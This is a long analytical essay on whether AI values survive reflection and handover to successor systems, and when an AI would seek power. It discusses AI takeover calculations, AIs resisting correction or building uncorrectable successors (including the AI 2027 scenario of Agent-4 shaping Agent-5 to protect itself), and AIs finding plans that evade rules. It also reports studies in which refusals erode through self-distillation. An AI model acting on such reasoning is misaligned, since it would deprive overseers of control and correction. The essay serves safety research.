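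Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward opposite ends of the map. Nearly every system recommends giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, because people built them all to fit such cases. Taken much further, utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality has everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds the example of classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, the latter of whom care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' is empty.

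He also takes an explanation Nate Soares gives for why AI goals will go wrong and applies it to people. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts, and their eventual behaviour to depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. Human minds fit this description fairly well. Much of what people want is also for themselves, their families or their communities, so people with the same kinds of desire can still be at odds.

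If nobody else's values are exactly right, this reasoning implies that each person should want to rule alone. They should not trust themselves next year either, since falling in love or reading a book might change their values a little. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and says that it is not Yudkowsky's view. He uses it to show that at least one premise needs softening, whether that is the claim about fragility, the expectation of extreme optimization, or the idea that reflection can lead almost anywhere. Evidence that people's values converge would also avoid the conclusion, but he calls convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

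He guesses that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But nobody has had the power to remake the universe, so we cannot test this directly against history. The comparison with people does not refute value fragility, but it is an objection to applying the claim to AIs while exempting people without saying so.

One reason people might be safer than the argument suggests is that their values often refer to other people's values. If one of Ann's goals is for Ben to get what he wants, giving Ann more power doesn't make their ideals diverge. The pony-themed AI of "Friendship is Optimal" had a goal of this kind, and its world kept much of what people valued. But reflection can remove that part of a person's values. The hedonist presumably once wanted his friends to get what they wanted, and stopped caring about this for its own sake when he decided that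 only pleasure mattered.

Another reply is that no one's values need to be in control. Imagine a society where each person wants plenty of food and doesn't care whether anyone else goes hungry. Each person's ideal world is useless to the others, yet they can all agree to build a machine that feeds everybody. The two friends could make a similar bargain by splitting the universe evenly. The hedonist would get a pleasure score of 55 and the preference theorist would get 50.5 for wants satisfied, and each would do far better than under the other's rule. This reply also applies to a near-miss AI, but only if people have enough power to make it share. Carlsmith suggests that alignment is partly a balance-of-power problem, although he warns that several AIs with bad values might check one another and still leave people with nothing.

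People may also agree more in what they do than in what they profess. On this view, a moral theory is largely a justification for instincts that most people share. A hedonist given the chance to replace his friends with blissful strangers might recoil and revise his theory. If human reflection works this way, people have an advantage over an AI that has learned the theories without the instincts. But an AI trained on human behaviour might have picked up something like those instincts.

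One critic tested the argument on population growth. Every birth adds a person with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, so the argument seems to imply that a larger population is worse for those already alive. That looks false, since more people also bring more trade and invention. The reply was that nobody in ordinary life is optimizing the universe, and that most people care about each other to some degree. A world in which 90% of people were sociopaths would be frightening even without a dictator.

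Others doubted that one person's private reflection is a good standard. Power changes people, and most intellectual progress comes from arguing with equals. Someone who reflected alone, with nobody able to overrule him, might end up less trustworthy than he started. There may also be no single set of true values inside a person for reflection to discover. What a person seems to want depends on how others interpret conflicting words and actions. In that case, it makes little sense to ask whether an AI's reflection departs from a single human answer, though some of the conclusions it might reach would still horrify almost everyone.

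### Whether there is a moral truth to find

All these worries assume that reflection need not lead different starting values to the same conclusions. According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If reflection tends to lead to such truths, a clever enough AI might correct its near-miss values by itself, as it would correct a mistake in arithmetic.

The usual obstacle is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis against two arguments.

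The first argument is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence can too, and would see that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice morally relevant facts and learning to notice other relevant facts may depend on each other. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but replies that knowing what it ought to do need not make it care. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to revise its goal, because doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

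The other argument, which Olle Häggström set out, tries to supply the missing motive:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. People and machines can know them, so a superintelligence would.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call this view moral internalism.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

Both premises have substantial support among specialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably smaller, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

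He accepts the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument but says the conclusion still doesn't follow. An amoralist, perhaps a psychopath who teaches moral philosophy, could give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. An internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that his claims about what he ought to do aren't genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which would not make anyone safer.

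Dung adds some support from machine learning. Developers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward they specify, even a meaningless one. Game-playing systems have collected points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether the same holds for the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

His paperclip example is less of an obstacle for an AI with near-miss values. Such an AI already cares about honesty, kindness and perhaps doing the right thing, so if it discovered that its idea of happiness was wrong, it might have a motive to correct that idea. Near misses are therefore the best case for the realist reply, and reflection is more promising for them than for goals that are alien from the start. The reply still fails if the AI cares about its own slightly different notion of rightness, because it could then understand the human notion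 perfectly and be as unmoved by it as the amoralist is.

An AI that protected its current values from revision would not correct the errors in them, but it would not systematize them into something stranger either. If an objective morality exists, people might not like it. Dung mentions that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good. Convergence on moral truth would therefore guarantee a good future, but living people might not recognize it as good.

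### What models do when they deliberate

Experiments on language models can show how extended or structured deliberation affects their output, but only over short periods. None of the experiments below follows a model acting for a long time on values it has revised.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports tests made before the model's release. In one test, researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only a loose instruction, such as that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness or their own existence, then turned to lavish gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness"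 appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. In an interview in Asterisk, *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls being startled that all of them followed nearly the same path. The model also reached this state in automated safety tests that assigned it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations, including one that began with plans for a criminal network and ended in fragments of Zen.

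Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to a game in which an AI copies a picture, then copies the copy, and so on until the result is a caricature. A slight bias at each step would be enough to produce this. Reflection could go wrong in the same way, without any single bad inference. If a model leans slightly towards some idea each time it considers its values, and nothing outside corrects it, it could end up with values far from those it started with.

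But the pattern is weak evidence about values. The copies had little to do except reply to each other. When they could end the conversation at any time, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began. When researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it praised them and concluded that such conversations served things it valued. But its praise doesn't show that it had been steering towards bliss, since it might have praised many other pleasant conversations too.

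Later models ended their conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a similar test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss ending in 32% of conversations, and none of the models from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 dwindled to single emoji in 66% and 57% of conversations. Mythos Preview stayed coherent but got stuck in 55% of its conversations, with both copies discussing why they could not end the exchange. How the conversations end therefore depends on the details of training, so these results don't support the idea that all reflection leads to one place. They also show that a particular drift can disappear from one generation of models to the next.

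*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares what a model values with what it does after thinking, using 4,941 requests for advice about personal and ethical dilemmas. For each request, a model rated whether good advice should encourage or discourage each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote advice twice, once immediately and once, in a separate run, after four steps of explicit reasoning. Other models labelled the values the advice expressed. The score measures how well those labels matched the model's own ratings, with 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the results for four models on the same 500 dilemmas.

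| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

With reasoning, three of the four models gave advice that matched their stated values less closely, while Gemini's matched slightly better. On the full set of dilemmas, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. Its reasoning often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation, which its advice then left out. Security and concern for others were more likely to remain in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training for socially acceptable answers may explain this. They also found that checking and rewriting the final advice improved its match with the stated values more than correcting the reasoning did.

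The automated labels agreed only moderately well with human ones. Labelling mistakes would lower both scores, so they explain the poor overall match better than they explain the drop after reasoning. One possible explanation for the drop is that a model thinking about a dilemma in detail finds good reasons to depart from a rating it gave in the abstract, which most people would call reflection. The study still shows that reasoning about values doesn't reliably bring behaviour into line with them, at least in these models, most of which are now well behind the leading ones.

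Another experiment bears more directly on Ngo's two forces. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, received written descriptions of their own identity, some coherent and others deliberately contradictory. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several alternatives. Over 4,200 trials, every coherent identity got a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart, so the models favoured consistency. But in 36 of the 48 set-ups where a model already had a contradictory identity, that identity got the highest average rating of all the options.

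Most of this loyalty came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, and Grok tended to notice them in every identity but its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them in its own as well. Sometimes it rejected the identity, but sometimes it argued that the tensions were productive, or set aside the planted sentences and endorsed the rest. In Ngo's terms, conservatism often outweighed simplicity, though less often in the more capable models. An identity given in a model's instructions is much shallower than a value acquired in training, and rating an identity does not commit the model to anything. Still, these models did not discard whatever didn't fit as soon as they saw a tidier alternative.

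## Whether values survive being passed to successor systems

An AI whose values survive its own deliberation could still fail to pass them on to the replacement it builds. The replacement has to learn its values from training data, grades on its answers and whatever else its builder sets up, and it may learn different ones.

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI, according to the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern"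 that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

Much of this work need not affect a successor's values, since a model can write faster training code without changing what the successor learns. But earlier models also write or rank many of the answers from which later models learn how to behave, as Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*.

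### Copying, selection and redesign

An AI may try to pass on its exact values and still fail, because no set of grades covers every case and the successor fills the gaps in its own way. This copying error is unintended and may shift the values in any direction.

Values can also change because the builder selects for something else. If it trains ten candidates and keeps the best programmer, and candidates that cut corners pass slightly more tests, corner-cutting will spread without anyone wanting it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both its own code and its method of making improvements. A deliberately contaminated benchmark led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote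 insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

An AI may deliberately give its successor values that differ from its own. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does this to protect itself when it designs Agent-5. An AI could also do it with good intentions, if it reflects on its values, decides that one is a mistake and leaves it out of the next system. A deliberate redesign can change values greatly in a single step, whereas copying errors need many generations to add up to a large change.

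### A hundred generations of small errors

Small errors accumulate fastest when they point the same way and nothing corrects them. In a simple model, an AI's values are a point on a line, which starts at 0 (the original values) and moves by 1 at each handover.

If each error is equally likely to go left or right, many of them cancel. The average squared distance from 0 grows by 1 per generation, so the typical distance after n generations is √n. After 100 generations that is 10, compared with 100 if every error goes the same way.

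Now suppose each generation removes 20% of the deviation it inherited before adding a random error of its own. This leaves 80% of the distance, or 64% of its square, so the average squared distance v eventually settles where v = 0.64v + 1. That gives v ≈ 2.8, or a typical distance of about 1.7.

| Typical distance after 100 generations | No correction | 5% corrected each time | 20% corrected each time |
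|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in random directions | 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Errors all in one direction | 100 | 20 | 5 |

Even weak correction helps a great deal, but it has to be towards the original values. Comparing a generation only with its predecessor reveals just the latest error, because it treats earlier errors as correct. To get the benefit shown in the right-hand columns, developers therefore need to check each generation against a lasting record of human judgements or against living people.

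Selection has only a small effect on values in each generation, but the effect accumulates because it is always in the same direction. Suppose a builder makes ten candidates whose values vary randomly around its own, with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the best programmer. Suppose also that programming skill has a correlation of only 0.1 with a deviation to the right. The best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above average in skill, so its values are on average about 0.15 to the right of the builder's. Over 100 generations this adds up to about 15, more than the typical random drift of 10. Correcting 20% of the accumulated shift in each generation would keep its average below 1.

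These numbers measure only distance, but the formal models showed that the harm depends more on the kind of error than on its size. Errors in real handovers will also vary in size, and a single redesign could introduce more error than a century of copying.

### Why an AI would want its successor to share its goals

An agent that plans carefully has a strong reason to give its successor the goals it has now, because it judges possible futures by those goals. A paperclip maximizer would pass on its goal for this reason, and so would an AI that wants people to have real friends. That AI would rather build a successor with the same aim than one that cares only about the feeling of friendship, even if the second would be pleased with its own results.

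This reasoning depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter compared three designs in 2016, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes their results. Self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future with the utility function it will have then, so it can guarantee itself a high score by switching to a goal that anything would satisfy. An "ignorant" agent overlooks how a new goal would change its later behaviour, so it is indifferent to changing its goal and may do so.

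Harmless here means harmless by the agent's own standards. If an AI with nearly human values preserves its goals, it will preserve the error in them, and it may resist people who try to correct that error. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent has an incentive to alter the human process that enforces its goals if that process stands in its way. If people can correct each generation of AI, it would be an advantage for them if the AI were slightly less committed to its own goals.

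This is one reason to want a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions and accepts correction even though its values are imperfect. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that creating a corrigible agent is of little value if the agent replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't corrigible. An AI could accept every correction to itself and still build a successor that refuses correction, much as Carlsmith's AI that is averse to lying builds a second AI that lies for it.

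The paper proposes changing the agent's goal so that the agent loses nothing by accepting correction, and so that the same is true of every agent it creates, directly or through other agents. The modified goal also penalizes creating agents that lack this property. Under certain conditions, this makes the goals of the agent and all its successors corrigible. The proof uses a simplified model in which the actions that create uncorrectable successors are known. Nobody could list those actions in advance for a real AI that writes software, and one of them might look like an ordinary improvement to a training script.

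Current AI systems may not have the kind of goal that this theory assumes. They may instead have a mixture of attitudes, some about their own conduct and others about the world, and such a mixture does not determine which of those attitudes a successor needs. An AI like this might hand over to a successor that lacks half its values without acting against any of them.

### Why it is hard to trust a smarter successor

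Even an agent that knows exactly what it wants its successor to value has to find out whether it has succeeded. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem with agents that act only on mathematical proof. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very like itself, goals included, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build one fails, for a reason related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems:

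1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof. It cannot check the successor's actions individually, because it doesn't yet know what they will be. It therefore has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.
3. Since the two share a proof system, this means proving that the agent's own system never proves anything false about safety.
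4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent cannot prove the general claim, so it cannot approve the successor.

The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because the stronger system can show that the weaker one is sound. But that successor could approve only an AI with an even weaker system. Each AI in a line that was supposed to grow more capable would therefore have a weaker proof system than the one before it.

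An agent cannot check a smarter successor by simulating it and inspecting everything it would do, because an agent that could predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor in abstract terms instead, as you might be sure that a chess program will beat you without knowing any of its moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a technical report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. They concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend the proof-based models as the best available at the time.

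Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. It proves that certain agents that follow updateless decision theory would trust their later selves. This theory recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation you were in.

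An example from their paper shows why an agent that doesn't follow this theory might rewrite itself even if its goals never change. A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money, so many agents would refuse. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. An agent that expects such offers and knows it would refuse has a reason to change how its later self makes decisions.

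The proofs rest on strong assumptions. One assumes that the agent chooses its plan for every situation in a single calculation, so there is no separate later self for it to trust. Another assumes that the agent's choices in different situations always fit together. Demski and colleagues describe this as a bold and unjustifiable assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They call their results mathematical sketches and say such theorems have a long way to go before they yield significant practical advice.

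In practice, developers use tests rather than proofs. One system proposes an update, and an automated check accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such check can always return a verdict while accepting every improvement and nothing else. The proof uses an update that first runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the verdict is wrong either way. The result holds even if the check can make random choices and may err a third of the time.

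This result concerns the worst case, and Moser and colleagues say that its ingredients are decades old. A check can easily avoid bad updates if it is allowed to miss improvements, since it could simply reject everything. Ordinary updates also don't contain a copy of the check and use it to do the opposite of what the check predicts, although a proposer that has learned how the check works might produce updates that come close.

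Their other result is closer to everyday practice. If the tests have a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, an exhaustive search can find every improvement, but only as measured by the tests. They prove that a chain of accepted updates can raise the test score in every round while the true score falls in every round. Suppose a test covers only an AI's first hour of behaviour, and each update makes that hour 1 point better but later behaviour 2 points worse. After 100 updates, each of which looked like an improvement when it was accepted, the test score is up by 100 and the true score is down by 100.

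An AI that builds successors therefore has an alignment problem of its own. It has some advantages over people, since it can copy itself exactly and may be able to inspect its values more directly. But an exact copy is no smarter than the original, and a smarter successor needs new training. A near-miss AI that understood this might delay building a successor or ask for the same safeguards that its developers want. It might also build one anyway because a rival would otherwise do so first.

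### Models that learn from their predecessors

Researchers have begun to run small experiments on how values fare when one AI system hands over to another. Roe and colleagues gave a language model a trait, had it write training data for the next model, and repeated the process. The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model that had it.

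The experiments used three training methods. In supervised finetuning, the new model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In synthetic document finetuning, used for three of the traits, it learned from free-form documents instead. For both methods, every cycle restarted from the original model, so only the data passed from one generation to the next.

Under these two methods, traits mostly persisted or faded. In the document experiments, a trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials. Given enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. The few increases were also sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but fell almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when there were 26. That growth did not recur in any of ten repeats with different random choices, although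 sycophancy grew again in five of ten. Models whose traits did grow tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emoji associated with luck.

The third method, preference training, teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each cycle continued training the latest model. Unlike with the first two methods, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. The models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences got shorter. When each cycle started from the original model instead, the growth disappeared in nearly every setting, and in the one exception it stopped after the second cycle.

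Roe and colleagues' explanation of the contrast is much like the drift arithmetic. Imitation loses a little of the trait each time, while continual preference training pushes every generation further from the original in the same direction. Their paper's title uses the mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. The term describes the first two methods well but continual preference training badly, and laboratories commonly use preference training to shape how a model behaves. The researchers single out sycophancy as a trait likely to grow, because users may keep preferring agreeable answers.

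The experiments were small. They used 12 questions per trait, models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and far less data than a leading laboratory would. The researchers also planted the initial traits, so the experiments could show whether a trait grows but not whether a new one appears.

### Refusals that disappear

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that recursive self-distillation can introduce a fault that the original model didn't have. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text that the student doesn't, and the student learns to answer as the teacher would. The improved student then becomes the next teacher. Developers use this method to make models more capable without more human supervision.

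The researchers applied it to models that refused a small set of harmful requests, adding only text that was harmless in itself. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. In the variant with the largest effect, Phi-4 14B went from complying with 26% of requests to 94%, and Qwen3 14B from 31% to 97%. These figures come from the training stage at which the models did worst. The models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions.

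Other variants had smaller effects. When a simulated user praised Qwen3 14B for its refusals, compliance still rose to as much as 64%. When the extra text discouraged compliance, as a control, compliance stayed about level or fell. Larger models were affected more. Among the Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, the 32-billion-parameter model.

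Preliminary runs with randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect, which offers some reassurance about everyday self-training. But the researchers also found particular harmless requests that did weaken the models' refusals, so a developer could not guarantee safety just by reading the training data and removing anything that looked dangerous.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the extra text slightly changes how the teacher begins its answers, and that each round builds on the previous change. Safety training seems to act mainly on an answer's first few words, so a small shift there can turn a refusal into compliance. After enough rounds, the models stopped producing sensible text.

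### Why the two results differ

Neither paper discusses the other, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most likely cause is whether each training cycle restarts from the original model. Roe and colleagues' first two methods did this, which limited how far any generation could move. Self-distillation did not, and neither did the continual preference training that made traits grow, so the two papers agree on this point.

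A repeated push in one direction probably matters as well. The extra text tilted the teacher in every round, whereas a model that only imitates its predecessor has no particular direction in which to drift. Continuing from the latest model cannot be enough to cause damage by itself, because random harmless requests did none. A refusal may also be easier to lose than a mystical tone is to strengthen, since a refusal depends on a few words and the tone runs through the whole answer.

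One could test the first explanation by repeating the self-distillation experiment but restarting from the original model each round. If compliance still rose above 90%, restarting would be a much weaker safeguard than Roe and colleagues' results suggest.

Restarting also does not prevent every trait from passing through data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student through seemingly unrelated data. For instance, a student trained on number sequences written by a teacher that prefers owls can pick up the same preference. A person checking the data would see only numbers. The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point, so a successor built on a different base would probably not be affected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that subliminal learning requires the teacher to have the trait already, whereas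 in their experiment the unsafe behaviour appeared only as the rounds went on.

### Traits are not yet goals

The experiments measured tone, opinions, preferences and refusals, all of which can show up in a single answer. A long-term goal would show up in what a system works towards over many decisions, especially in situations its training never covered. A model might stay friendly through 20 generations while its aims changed, or stop refusing requests even though its aims stayed much the same. It is also unclear how far the models in these experiments had long-term goals at all.

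Longer experiments on self-improving systems don't fill the gap, because they mostly tracked ability at tasks. Pu and colleagues compare one system that edited itself 15 times, another that went through two cycles of training and a third that ran 100 rounds of search. They consider it an open question whether goals and constraints last when an AI revises its own method of improvement and reuses it many times. A direct test would give a model an aim that takes many steps to pursue, let it train a line of successors for some other purpose, and then see what the last successor does when it has a real choice.

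## Whether a real system would optimize its values hard enough

A slightly wrong idea of happiness does little harm in an AI that only helps to run hospitals. For the error to produce an alien world, the AI would also have to value outcomes far in the future, seek resources without limit, consider plans far outside its job, and have the power to carry them out.

The usual picture of a dangerous AI assumes most of this. As Carlsmith pointed out in 2024, a paperclip maximizer values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, cares about all of time equally and wants only one thing. He suggested imagining instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of all three. Even a half-hearted effort to fill the world with paperclips would produce little that people value. It is much less clear how hard the odd assistant would have to optimize, and in which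 situations, before it behaved radically differently from a properly helpful one.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith argues that trying to take over the world would make sense for an AI only if, among other things, it had a long enough time horizon. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world unless it can do so in that time. Companies want AIs that can pursue goals over longer periods, such as making money over the next year. But it doesn't follow that these AIs will care about the whole future of the universe, and Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments.

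An AI also has to think of taking over before it can try. Someone going out for coffee doesn't consider seizing the government to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if it came to mind. That person is reliably safe because they would reject the plan, while an AI that would like the plan is safe only until it thinks of it.

Writers on AI risk expect very different AI systems to seek power because power is useful for many goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes this claim using decision theory and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he concludes that it may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

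### When a small share is enough

Carlsmith raised the possibility in 2024 that an AI might get 99% of what it wants from very few resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. This could affect whether it attempts a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and its best option that leaves people in charge is worth B. If it chooses by expected value, it will attempt a takeover only when its probability of success is greater than B. If B is 0.99, it needs a better than 99% chance of success, but if B is 0.02 because it considers a human-run future almost worthless, a 3% chance is enough.

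Scruples make a takeover even less attractive to the AI. If it dislikes the lies that a takeover would require, and this dislike subtracts 0.05 on the same scale, even certain success is worth only 0.95. An AI with B at 0.99 would then never try.

Nick Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.99% sure. Perfect certainty would add 0.0001 to its expected score. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the expected loss would be 0.01, a hundred times the gain. Bostrom's example works only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, and Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments in general depend heavily on this assumption.

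Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a large mixture of preferences, of which "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could then never fully satisfy the mixture, since it could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI with strange goals might have only a few of them. Even if one is open-ended, the AI's other motives may outweigh the reason it gives to take over. For example, someone who wanted both a paperclip and a week with their family would not leave for a month-long campaign of conquest to be more certain of getting the paperclip.

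This protection disappears once an AI can take over easily and safely, because then even the last 1% is worth having. Goals that take few resources to satisfy therefore help most with AIs that are capable enough to be useful but would probably fail if they rebelled.

One proposal would have developers exploit this. If an AI mainly wants high scores on its tasks, they could guarantee it a nearly perfect score every time, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they catch it undermining their control. The AI would then have little reason to attempt a takeover unless it trusted its chances of success more than it trusted the developers to keep their promise. However, its other goals might then drive its behavior. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for lasting power, satisfying the first wish would leave the second to determine most of what it does, although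 the AI would still have its guaranteed scores to lose. Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants, and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own when it was offered a choice of rewards to test the proposal.

### Sovereign and corrigible AIs

In November 2025, Carlsmith argued that developers should avoid building sovereign AIs, the kind for which value fragility matters most. A sovereign AI is one that people trust to optimize the future for its own values without accepting human correction. He grants, for the sake of argument, that such an AI's values would have to be exactly right, and that current methods probably can't achieve this. He thinks a corrigible AI could be much stranger and still be safe, because it follows instructions and accepts correction.

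The difference is whether the AI judges outcomes or actions. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible would tell one lie to prevent five, while an AI with a rule against lying would refuse, even if refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions the way the second AI treats its rule. Such an AI checks whether an action follows its instructions now, so it accepts being shut down even though it will follow no instructions afterwards. It can still work towards a distant goal when told to, such as raising a client's income ten years from now, but it does so to follow the instruction, without independently wanting the client to be rich.

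A rule of this kind works as a filter, so the AI has to recognize dishonest actions and reject them. This is easier than finding the most honest action possible, just as recognizing a dog in a photograph is easier than producing the most dog-like image. If an AI did look for the most honest action by a slightly wrong standard, the result would probably be odd rather than dangerous. Long-term goals are riskier because almost any of them gives an AI some reason to seek power.

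Developers can also limit how many situations give the AI a chance to do serious damage. If the AI misbehaves in one of them, it might do something useless or bizarre that has nothing to do with gaining power. Carlsmith says he has seen no argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the one for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that a change in an AI's decision-making rules too small to affect its behaviour in tests would probably lead to a catastrophic bid for power.

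He makes an exception for a rule that holds back a separate, powerful goal, because a small flaw in that rule could be disastrous. If the AI pursues the goal only because of its instructions, a flaw in how it follows instructions may also weaken its pursuit of the goal. The AI would then become less useful, which is much easier to deal with.

### Plans that go around the rules

Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that a corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than a sovereign one. They still expect the attempt to build one to fail. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky describes a corrigible AI as one that has the wrong goals and an incentive to take over, yet "somehow fails to kill us".

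They argue, in part, that corrigibility conflicts with how capable agents pursue goals. Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful AI will act as if it were maximizing one consistent utility function, because an agent that doesn't can be made to waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. A rule that forbids one lie now, even when telling it would prevent five later, does not fit a single fixed utility function over the history of the world.

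Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at every moment even if they change over time. For example, it might care greatly each day about not lying that day. He doubts that the theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument rule this out. Inconsistency may also do an agent little harm. People who want to be more successful usually gain more from exercise or a course in public speaking than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

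Carlsmith takes a more practical version of the objection seriously. An AI told to make money legally could often make more by breaking the law, so the harder it searches for profitable plans, the more often it will find ones that test the limits of the rule. If developers block its best plan, it may find the nearest one they forgot to block. An AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements, and if developers forbid that too, it might arrange for people to mislead themselves. A list of forbidden acts would have to cover every route to power, and a superintelligence might have a great many. He concedes that this problem would arise even for an AI whose scruples matched human ideals perfectly.

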